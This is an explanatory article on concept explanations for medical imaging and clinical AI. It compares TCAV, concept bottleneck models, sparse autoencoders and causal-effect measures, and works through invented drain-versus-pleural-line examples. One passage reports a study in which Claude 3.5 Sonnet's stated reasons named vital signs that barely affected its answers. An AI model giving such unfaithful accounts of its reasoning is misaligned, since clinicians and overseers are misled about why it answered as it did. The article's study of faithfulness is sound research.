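# Concept explanations in medical AI: clinical plausibility and causal evidence

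## What concept explanations are and what they claim

A concept explanation accounts for a medical AI model's output in terms that clinicians already use, such as a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on a chest X-ray, rather than in pixels, words or raw numbers. An early example is in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which examined a neural network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable complication of diabetes that threatens sight. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and the network often graded mild cases 2 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues scored how its output for grade 1 responded to various named findings. A type of aneurysm that doctors take as a sign of a higher grade scored high, which would explain the error. The doctor they consulted said she would like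 to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance in mild cases.

Her reaction shows the appeal of such explanations, since she could dispute the model's grading in her own vocabulary, but it does not show that the explanation was right. A finding can make good clinical sense as a reason for a grade without having had any effect on the model's output. The measurement does not test whether the grade would drop if someone retouched the photographs to remove the aneurysms.

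In this literature, a concept is a property that a clinician can name and recognise in an image or a note. Researchers connect concepts to models in several quite different ways, and saying that a model made a prediction "because" of a concept means something slightly different in each.

### How the explanations are made

A neural network turns an image into long lists of numbers, its activations, one list per layer, and no single number need correspond to anything with a clinical name. Kim and colleagues look for the concept as a direction among these numbers. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), goes as follows:

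1. Collect images that show the concept, and a second set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.
4. For each image $x$ of a class $k$ (say, all retinas of grade 4), compute how fast the network's output for that class, $h_{l,k}$, rises as the activations move along the vector:

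$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which the output rises:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with a positive } S}{\text{number of images in class } k}$$

If the output rises for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8, even if all 80 rises are tiny, because the score counts signs and ignores sizes (Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead). The score describes a whole class, not a particular patient. Step 3 yields a vector for any two sets of images, even random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), a later application to the same disease, used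 20 negative sets per concept.

If the classifier in step 3 works well, the concept is decodable, meaning that one can predict it from the model's activations. This can be true whether or not the model uses that information. Step 4 improves on this by bringing in the output, but it moves the activations along a mathematical direction, which may not be the change a real aneurysm would cause. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even when a combination of activations predicts a concept accurately, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

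Their own answer is to build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model computes

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for a set of named concepts and $f$ computes the output from those scores and nothing else. In their medical example $x$ is a knee X-ray, $g$ produces ten scores for findings such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space, and $f$ turns the ten scores into a grade of osteoarthritis. Training needs X-rays on which radiologists have already graded the findings. One can train $g$ and $f$ separately, one after the other, or jointly, with a weight that sets how much accuracy on the concepts counts against accuracy on the final grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can then overwrite the score, and $f$ returns a new grade.

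In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores are the only route to the output, so nobody needs to search for a link between the two. The weak point is the label, because a score called "bone spurs" does not necessarily track bone spurs. In one jointly trained version that put little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted scores with the radiologists' true values made the grades slightly worse. Some designs also add a side channel from the X-ray straight to the output to make up for concepts missing from the list, but Koh and colleagues point out that one can then no longer intervene cleanly on a single concept.

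Concept activation vectors and bottleneck models both require someone to pick the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features of which only a few are active at a time. *SCALE* (2026), a project on microscope slides of tumours, uses the plain form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

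Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $z$ the list of features (ReLU sets every negative value to zero) and $\hat{x}$ the attempt to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

averaged over many examples. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. In *SCALE* the autoencoder expands 1,536 numbers per image tile into 12,288 features. Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest values.

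The features have no names at first, so a person or a language model gives each one a name, called its feature label. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, showed images on which a feature was highly active to the vision-language model MedGemma and asked it for a description. A separate run of MedGemma was then tested on picking the right description out of five. The same model therefore wrote and checked the labels, and Wesp and colleagues list evaluation by experts as a next step. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma in a similar way on chest X-rays and obtained labels such as "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations". Another of its labels combines severe pulmonary edema, air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema. A clinician would count those as three findings, so it is hard to say what it would mean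 for a diagnosis to depend on "the" concept that the label names.

Many of these autoencoders also work on general-purpose models that make no diagnosis, so labelling their features does not by itself explain one. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extracts about 5,000 sparse patterns with the help of a chest X-ray classifier and fits a logistic regression on them, so that every prediction is a weighted sum, with 20 to 50 patterns per finding. The sum explains the logistic regression exactly, but it explains the original classifier only to the extent that the two compute their answers in the same way, which needs separate evidence. When they published, Tang and colleagues had not yet named the patterns or had radiologists check the explanations.

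One can also keep the sparsity and fix the names beforehand. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, do this for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They take 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from web captions, make their vectors the columns of a matrix $C$, and describe an image with vector $z$ by solving

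$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle z, \sigma(Cw) \rangle \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The solution is the smallest set of phrases whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the image ($\sigma$ rescales the sum to length one). Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave about 10 to 30 phrases per image. They rule out negative weights because, they argue, "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. In medicine, the absence of a finding often matters a great deal, so a clinical phrase bank would need separate entries for absent findings.

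SpLiCE assumes, among other things, that adding CLIP's vectors combines the concepts they represent, and that its image and text vectors are aligned. Bhalla and colleagues found that they are not fully aligned, and re-centre both sets to compensate. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as primarily a method of interpretation. Its weights describe what CLIP represents in an image, and a diagnosis would again need a further model.

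The cheapest method is to ask. A language model that answers a question about a patient can also write out which facts in the case led to its answer, and nobody has to open the model up. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, make such reasons testable by giving each concept two numbers. One is the causal concept effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(P_i \,\|\, P_0)$$

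Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the original case. $P_i$ is the distribution of its answers to a rewritten case in which the concept takes the $i$-th of its $n$ alternative values and everything else stays the same. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The average is over all $n$ alternative values. For medical cases, Matton and colleagues deleted facts instead of replacing them, because it is hard to say what should follow when, for instance, a measure of heart function goes from 30 to 35. The other number, the explanation-implied effect, is how often the model's written explanations present the concept as a reason. The explanations are faithful by this measure if the two numbers rise and fall together across the concepts in a case.

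The first number is based on the causal effect of a concept on the output, which is the change in the output when only the concept changes and all else stays fixed. This definition is not limited to language models. It also applies to a retinal photograph, a knee X-ray or a feature of an autoencoder, although changing only the concept is much harder in some of these cases than in others.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

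The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which runs through this field, comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Medical papers often call faithfulness "fidelity". A plausible explanation may not be faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text. Its explanations may read very well, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its decision. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

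Their most useful conclusion for medicine is that people should not be asked to judge faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Radiologists' approval of an explanation is therefore evidence only of its plausibility, however many radiologists are asked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also use a thought experiment to rule out users' performance as a test. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg don't exempt models with a transparent design either, because they treat the interpretability of such models as a claim that needs checking like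 any other. The bottleneck model whose concept scores had drifted from the radiologists' shows why that check is needed.

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of a model's "true reasoning process". They add that any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some inputs, and they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For concept explanations, a workable but narrower approach is to compare the importance that an explanation assigns to a concept with the concept's causal effect on the output. This can be measured, but it leaves out how the model gets from the concept to the answer.

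*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into evidence, which is any information that comes out of the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning people give to that evidence. In the retinopathy case, the TCAV score is the evidence, and "the network overgrades mild cases because of aneurysms" is the interpretation. The interpretation can be unfaithful even if the score is calculated correctly.

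Both properties appear in a scheme for medical imaging from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria, to apply in this order:

1. Consistency: the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, for example through noise or a small rotation of the image.
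2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what human experts have marked as the truth, such as the outline of a lesion.
3. Fidelity: the explanation agrees with the mechanisms the model used to reach its output.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps a clinician to do a given task, which only a study with medical professionals can establish.

According to its disclaimer, the article reflects its authors' views, not FDA policy. It sets no passing threshold for any criterion. Lago and colleagues developed the scheme using heatmaps, which highlight regions of an image, and offer it as a starting point for concept-based methods. They define plausibility a little more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, as agreement with expert annotation rather than the power to convince. An explanation that misses the lesion could therefore persuade a reader without being plausible in their sense.

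Lago and colleagues illustrate the difference between plausibility and fidelity with a hypothetical classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights this information scores low on plausibility, because there is no tumour there, and high on fidelity, because the classifier depends on it. The explanation is good, but the classifier needs to be fixed. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Chest drains and scanner marks are other examples.

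Lago and colleagues want a method to be judged plausible before anyone tests its fidelity, partly to save experts' time. But a developer who screened individual explanations in that order would discard the one in the example above without learning that it was true. They also advise evaluating the two properties independently, which is safer.

### Three claims in one sentence

A reader can take the explanation "The model graded this knee as severe because of the bone spurs" as any of three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The recognition claim is that clinicians can find the bone spurs on the X-ray and accept them as a sensible reason for the grade. The output claim is that the model's grade would change if only the bone spurs were different. The disease claim is that bone spurs play a causal part in the patient's arthritis.

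One of the exam questions that Matton and colleagues used shows that doctors can recognise a concept as relevant even if it is not a cause. The task is to identify the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse, refuses food and insists that she is fat. The explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, always mentioned her vital signs, which any doctor would recognise as relevant, but deleting them had little effect on the model's answers. The vital signs also did not cause her eating disorder and are far more likely a result of it.

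The background information in Lago and colleagues' example satisfies only the output claim. It determines the classifier's output, but no clinician would accept it as a sign of disease, and it did not cause anyone's illness.

A concept can cause a disease without affecting a model's prediction of that disease. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was causing stomach ulcers long before the 1980s, when most doctors still blamed stress and acid. A model that predicted ulcers from age and diet alone would have given the same output whether or not the patient was infected.

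A concept can be recognizable to doctors and affect a model's output without being a cause of disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a bottleneck model that uses swelling to grade arthritis. Doctors recognize swelling, and overwriting the swelling score changes the grade, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not make it arthritic. Editing a concept inside a model tests the model and gives no evidence about what the same change would do to a patient.

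Some research studies patients directly instead of explaining a diagnostic model. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on data from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests, and looked for features that precede disease. A feature labelled as liver cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins) was associated with higher odds of later liver cancer. The association reappeared in external cohorts, meaning patients from institutions whose data had not been used to build the features. This makes the association dependable but does not show that the feature is a cause. The feature covers both cirrhosis, which doctors regard as a cause of liver cancer, and varices, which they regard as another consequence of cirrhosis. Holland and colleagues also found features for tubes and drains, and warn that these could confound predictions.

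The claim that a concept affects a model's output requires evidence from intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability methods by whether they observe a model or intervene on it. One kind of intervention is ablation, which removes a concept or feature from the model's computation or input to see whether the output changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies ablation to the reasons that language models give for clinical answers. Another kind uses a counterfactual input, such as a patient's image or text altered in one respect. Decoding a concept from the model's activations counts as observation, even when the decoding is accurate.

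## Why a plausible concept may have no effect on the output

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so drains and collapsed lungs tend to appear on the same X-rays. A model that responds only to the drain will therefore flag most X-rays of collapsed lungs. An explanation that attributes the model's output to the collapsed lung will look right to a radiologist and pass several of the usual technical tests.

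### Three levels of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention, and counterfactuals. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) introduces them to medical readers through the dispute over smoking. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, which is an association. The statistician Ronald Fisher accepted this association but denied that it showed a cause. An intervention would settle the matter by randomly assigning people to smoke or not, as a drug trial assigns treatments, and counting the cancers. A counterfactual question is about something nobody observed, such as whether a particular smoker with cancer would have stayed healthy without cigarettes.

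Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the levels to research on the insides of neural networks, mostly language models. Carried over to a chest X-ray model, their scheme looks like this:

| Level | Question | Methods that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations differ between films with and without the finding? | Probes, feature labels |
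| Intervention | Does the output change when someone changes the film or the activations? | Ablation, edited inputs |
| Counterfactual | Would the output for this patient have been different without the finding? | Intervention plus assumptions about what else would have been different |

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations, shows that the concept can be decoded from them. A feature label is good if it predicts when the feature is active, but this is also an association and does not show how the feature affects the output. Joshi and colleagues group TCAV with the probes. This is a little harsh, since TCAV measures how the output responds to a small change in the activations. However, the link between the direction of that change and its clinical name is still only an association.

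Ablation provides interventional evidence. If ablating part of a network changes the output, that part affects the output on the inputs tested. Other parts may affect it too, because a network can carry the same information along several routes.

The counterfactual level is partly easier for an image classifier than Joshi and colleagues suggest, since anyone can feed an altered film to the model and read the output. It is harder to know what the altered film should look like. Without the collapsed lung, the patient would probably have had no drain either, so "this film without the collapse" could mean a film with the drain or one without it. Boge and Mosig point out that nobody can settle such questions by producing a real patient with one part of the anatomy changed.

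Papers often word their findings one or two levels above what their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The most extreme cases typically came from probing studies, where authors wrote that a model "encodes" something they had only decoded. Language models classified the claims and agreed with each other only moderately, and the share drops to 47% if some stock phrases are treated as harmless. The study measured wording, so it does not estimate how many findings are wrong.

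### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the causal effect of a concept on the output into a formula. For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a model with output $f$, it is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the concept to that value and changes nothing else, and $E$ is the average over images. Without the $do$, the formula becomes

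$$E[f \mid C=1] - E[f \mid C=0]$$

which compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that happen not to. Films with effusions also differ from other films in the age of the patients, the machines used and the tubes in the picture, and this second difference picks up all of that.

Goyal and colleagues compared a concept's TCAV score with its effect on the output, using images whose content they controlled. In one set, each image showed a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and in one version 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and switching a bar's colour did not change the output. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the maximum.

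They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, more often into one class than the other. Some of their results for both sets, with the percentages giving how often the cue appears in each of the two classes:

| Images and cue | Frequency of cue | True causal effect | Difference without $do$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
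| Bars, colour | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV counts only signs, so we would not expect its scores to match the effect sizes. The top row shows a more serious problem: a mild imbalance in the data produced a score of 0.76 even though it had no effect on the network.

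The same experiments show that a correlated cue does not always become a shortcut. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks tended not to use the pasted object. So a biased dataset is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but only testing the model can show whether it uses one.

*CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of text examples for measuring how a model's predictions change with a concept. It tested how well several leading explanation methods, including TCAV, predict those changes, and most did no better than a simple baseline.

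One limit of the definition is that it averages over patients, so a finding that raises the output for half of them and lowers it equally for the rest has an effect of zero. The measure that Matton and colleagues use for language models avoids this because it compares answers case by case and cannot be negative. The result also depends on how one changes the image, so pasting in a stock picture of a drain may not affect the output as a real drain does. Finally, the definition requires changing one concept alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this can be impossible when concepts exclude each other, and in medicine it can also be impossible when one finding is part of another. For example, the edge of a collapsed lung cannot be separated from the collapse, and a film with the edge erased but the dark space beside it left in place would match no real anatomy.

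### An invented example: the pleural line and the drain

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 show a pleural line, the visible edge of a lung that has come away from the chest wall. Of those 200, 160 also show a chest drain. Of the other 800 films, 40 show a drain. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs computes

$$\text{log-odds} = 4D - 2$$

where $D$ is 1 if the film shows a drain and 0 if not. Its activations hold $D$ and nothing else. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$, and log-odds of −2 to a probability of 0.12. The model flags every film above 0.5, which means every film with a drain.

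Now suppose that someone who doesn't know this tries to explain the model.

1. They check its performance. It flags 160 of the 200 films with a pleural line (80%) and 40 of the 800 without one (5%), which looks like a decent detector of pleural lines.
2. They train a probe for "pleural line" on the activations. The best it can do is to answer yes whenever $D$ is 1. That is right for 160 films with the line and 760 without, so the accuracy is 92%. (Always answering no would get 80%.)
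3. They run TCAV. The activations are a single number, so the concept vector can only point towards more $D$ or less $D$. It points towards more, because drains are commoner on films with the line. In that direction the log-odds rise at a rate of 4 on every film, and the TCAV score is 1. Vectors from random sets of films point up or down by chance and score about 0.5 on average, so the result passes the statistical test too.
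4. They show a radiologist the 200 films on which the activation is highest. The radiologist sees a pleural line on 160 of them and agrees that it is a good reason to suspect a collapsed lung.

Then they edit the films. Erasing the pleural line and leaving the drain changes nothing, because $D$ stays the same. Erasing the drain and leaving the line cuts the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. The causal effect of the line is therefore 0 and that of the drain is 0.76. If they had only compared films with and without the line, they would have found average probabilities of

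$$0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.12 = 0.73$$

$$0.05 \times 0.88 + 0.95 \times 0.12 = 0.16$$

and a difference of 0.57, all of it due to the drains.

The mistake matters most for the 40 patients who have a pleural line and no drain. They need the model most because nobody has treated them yet, but it gives each of them a probability of 0.12, the same as for a patient with healthy lungs.

Ablating a direction does not show that it has been named correctly. Suppose that the investigators name the direction they found "pleural line" and set the activation along it to zero, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12 on every flagged film. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it does not test the name, which came from the probe. Even the pattern of changes supports the wrong name, since the output falls on 80% of the films with the line and on only 5% of the others. The evidence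 against the name comes from 80 films. Ablation has no effect on the 40 that have a line but no drain, and it lowers the output on the 40 that have a drain but no line.

### Identifiability

Another invented model does use the pleural line. It detects 80% of the lines and falsely detects one on 5% of films without a line, and its errors are unrelated to drains. Its log-odds are 2 when it detects a line and −2 when it doesn't.

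| Test | Model that reads the drain | Model that reads the line |
|---|---|---|
| Films with a line flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Films without a line flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the probe for "pleural line" | 92% | 92% |
| TCAV score for "pleural line" | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between films with and without a line | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Flagged films after ablating the direction | 0.88 → 0.12 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
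| Causal effect of the line | 0 | 0.57 |
| Causal effect of the drain | 0.76 | 0 |

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. All the results above the last two rows are compatible with an effect of either 0 or 0.57, so the effect of the line is not identifiable from those tests. Repeating the tests on more films would not help, because the two models would still give the same results.

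Sorting the films by whether they show a drain could reveal that a model reads the drain rather than the line, because within each group its output would be the same with and without the line. But someone has to think of drains first and record them. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounding factors for natural images, and a hospital film contains many candidates. If lines and drains always appeared together, sorting would be useless, and only edited films or new patients could separate the two. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about labels in general. Whether a label such as "honesty" holds depends on the examples used to assign it, and if the honest examples were all formal, "formality" would fit just as well.

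Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct accurately with few active features, and different sets of features can do this about equally well. Suppose a model represents effusion and enlarged heart as perpendicular directions $e$ and $h$, each of length one, and a film showing both as $e + h$. An autoencoder can reconstruct $e + h$ perfectly with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. It can also do so with one merged feature along $(e + h)/\sqrt{2}$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. If the two findings often occur together, as they do in heart failure, the penalty favours the merged feature, although a clinician would want them separate.

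Two training runs with different random starting points can end with different features for the same model. One run might produce an "effusion" feature that the other splits up or merges with something else. Joshi and colleagues say that low reconstruction error and sparsity cannot show which set of features is right, or that only one is. They recommend using training data in which the concepts vary separately, or at least explicitly stating the assumptions that would make the features unique. A developer who names the features from one run and calls them "the concepts the model uses" is assuming, without saying so, that those features are unique.

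High scores for concept labels do not show that the concepts affect the output. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Automatically generated labels can score highly on the features of such a network even though it has learned nothing. This is probably because random weights preserve some of the structure in the inputs, so a label that describes the inputs can predict when a feature will be active. The scores for labels on medical images, such as those from the five-way test that Wesp and colleagues gave MedGemma, would be easier to interpret next to scores from an untrained network of the same design.

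### How concept vectors mislead

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied concept activation vectors with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, so that they knew which properties determined the right answer. In one experiment, the network had to detect striped triangles, whatever their colour. When all colours and shapes were equally likely to go together, TCAV correctly gave high scores to stripes and triangles. When they changed the training images so that triangles were the only red shapes, red scored highly too. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vector for red had become similar to the vector for triangle, so red's score reflected the effect of triangles.

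They call this entanglement. Concepts can also be entangled negatively. Each shape has only one colour, so the vector for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". Medical findings overlap much more than coloured shapes do. In the retinopathy example from Kim and colleagues, aneurysms may have scored highly for grade 1 because of other retinal changes that accompany them, and the score alone cannot rule this out.

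A vector also belongs to one layer of the network. To have the same effect, vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from an earlier and a later layer would have to satisfy

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for all activations $a$, where $f$ is the computation between the layers. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ is a linear function plus one that repeats itself with period $v_1$, which a real network is unlikely to be. In practice the layers usually agreed on whether a concept raised or lowered the output, but not always. They scored agreement from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all on the same side), and 23% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less on the synthetic images, against 14% on ordinary photographs. A study that reports one layer may have picked one that disagrees with the rest.

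A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. For instance, if most effusions in a set of example chest X-rays are on the left, the vector could represent "effusion on the left" rather than effusion on either side.

Nicolson and colleagues then trained a melanoma classifier on photographs of skin lesions and built vectors for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and for three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. With random images as the negative examples, the linear classifiers behind the clinical vectors were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%. The classifiers for the shortcuts reached 80–90%, perhaps because a ruler is simpler to recognise than an irregular streak. This is a problem for clinical use, because the method works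 better on artefacts than on the findings a dermatologist wants to know about. The choice of negative images also changed what the vectors meant, and entanglement made some of the results impossible to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where in the image a vector is sensitive. Nicolson's doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), combines this work with a study of how explanations affect sonographers.

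The example images can change an explanation even when the model and the method stay the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two different collections of labelled images to explain one model that classifies photographs of places. A simple method that correlates concepts with predictions gave grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard as the top concepts for "hockey arena" with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Another method, which names individual neurons, gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons depending on the collection. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

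For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues built two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. Both vectors usually separated images with and without the concept well, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. One could therefore decode "ceiling" or "box" from at least two almost unrelated directions, and decoding accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. They compared the vectors and not the final TCAV scores, so some scores might still have agreed. They suspect the vectors differed because the collections do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Hospitals also differ in how common findings are, so it is risky to explain a model trained at one hospital with example images from another.

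Ramaswamy and colleagues also question explanations that present a concept as a step towards the answer. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and bathtubs, then toilets and bathtubs should be easier to learn than bathrooms, but they were harder. In average precision, "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the five concepts used to explain it scored between 9.6 and 39.9. Across the whole collection, the median was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for places. They conclude that a concept should be easily learnable before anyone uses it in an explanation, though learnability does not prove the explanation correct. They measured learnability with a linear classifier on another network's features, so the model being explained might have found some of the concepts easier. A medical model may likewise find it easier to recognise a severe case from the overall look of the film than to recognise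 each of the findings that radiologists would list.

Long lists of concepts also make errors harder for readers to spot. In a study using non-medical tasks, 125 online participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32.

### Concepts as mediators

In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried to show that a model uses a concept, as well as that the concept can be decoded from it. They studied a chest X-ray classifier, with concepts taken from radiology reports. For each concept, they used a sparse regression to find the hidden units that best predicted it, then treated those units as a mediator, a step on the path from the image to the output.

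For each film $x$, a generative network produced a version $x'$ that flipped the classifier's decision. The indirect effect of concept $k$ is the change in the output when only the concept's units take the values they have for $x'$:

$$IE_k = E\left[\frac{\Phi_2(V_k(x'),\, \bar{V}_k(x))}{f(x)} - 1\right]$$

$V_k$ stands for the concept's units, $\bar{V}_k$ for all other units in the layer, and $\Phi_2$ for the rest of the network. If the concept's units do not influence the decision, the effect is zero. The direct effect is the reverse, with everything except the concept's units taking its new value.

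Singla and colleagues ranked the concepts for an enlarged heart, pleural effusion and edema by their indirect effects, and the top concepts were ones that clinicians associate with each diagnosis. TCAV produced the same ten concepts in a different order. Randomly chosen units had little effect, so the results were not just noise.

This is evidence from intervention, which TCAV does not provide, and it shows that certain units matter. In the invented drain model, the unit "for the pleural line" would be the one that holds $D$. The altered film $x'$ would have no drain, because removing the drain flips the decision. The indirect effect would be $0.12/0.88 - 1 = -0.86$, the whole of the change, and the method would attribute the model's decision entirely to the pleural line. The method may therefore agree with TCAV because both found the right concepts, or because both use the same misleading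 names, since each picks its units or directions by correlation with labelled examples. Ruling out the second explanation would take films in which the named finding had changed, and not simply whatever flips the decision.

### When "causal" refers to the disease

The word "causal" can also describe what happens in patients. The Causality in Healthcare AI Hub (CHAI), a British research group, warns in the post *Causality in Explainable AI* that doctors may confuse causes in the patient with what drives a model. If an explanation lists low blood pressure as the main factor in a prediction of sepsis, doctors may think it describes what sepsis has done to the patient.

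XpertCausal is a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays that is causal in the sense that diseases produce findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, point out that most bottleneck models run from findings to disease, while in the body the disease comes first. A radiologist on the team filled in a table of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels, marking each pair as strongly, weakly or not associated. Absent lung markings, for instance, go strongly with a collapsed lung. The chance of seeing finding $k$ is then

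$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k) \prod_{j:\,y_j = 1} (1 - \eta_{jk})$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength with which disease $j$ produces the finding and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that it appears for some other reason. The formula treats each disease as an independent chance to produce the finding. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.05$ and two diseases with strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, the probability is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.60$.

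A neural network first scores the film for the 11 findings. XpertCausal then uses Bayes' rule to infer which diseases most likely produced them. The radiologist's table seems to have helped. On films from the dataset used for training, XpertCausal separated the diagnoses better (area under the curve 0.80) than an unrestricted version that learned all the associations from data (0.76) or a bottleneck model without the disease-to-finding structure (0.74). The unrestricted version also learned some odd associations, including one from collapsed lung to "unremarkable".

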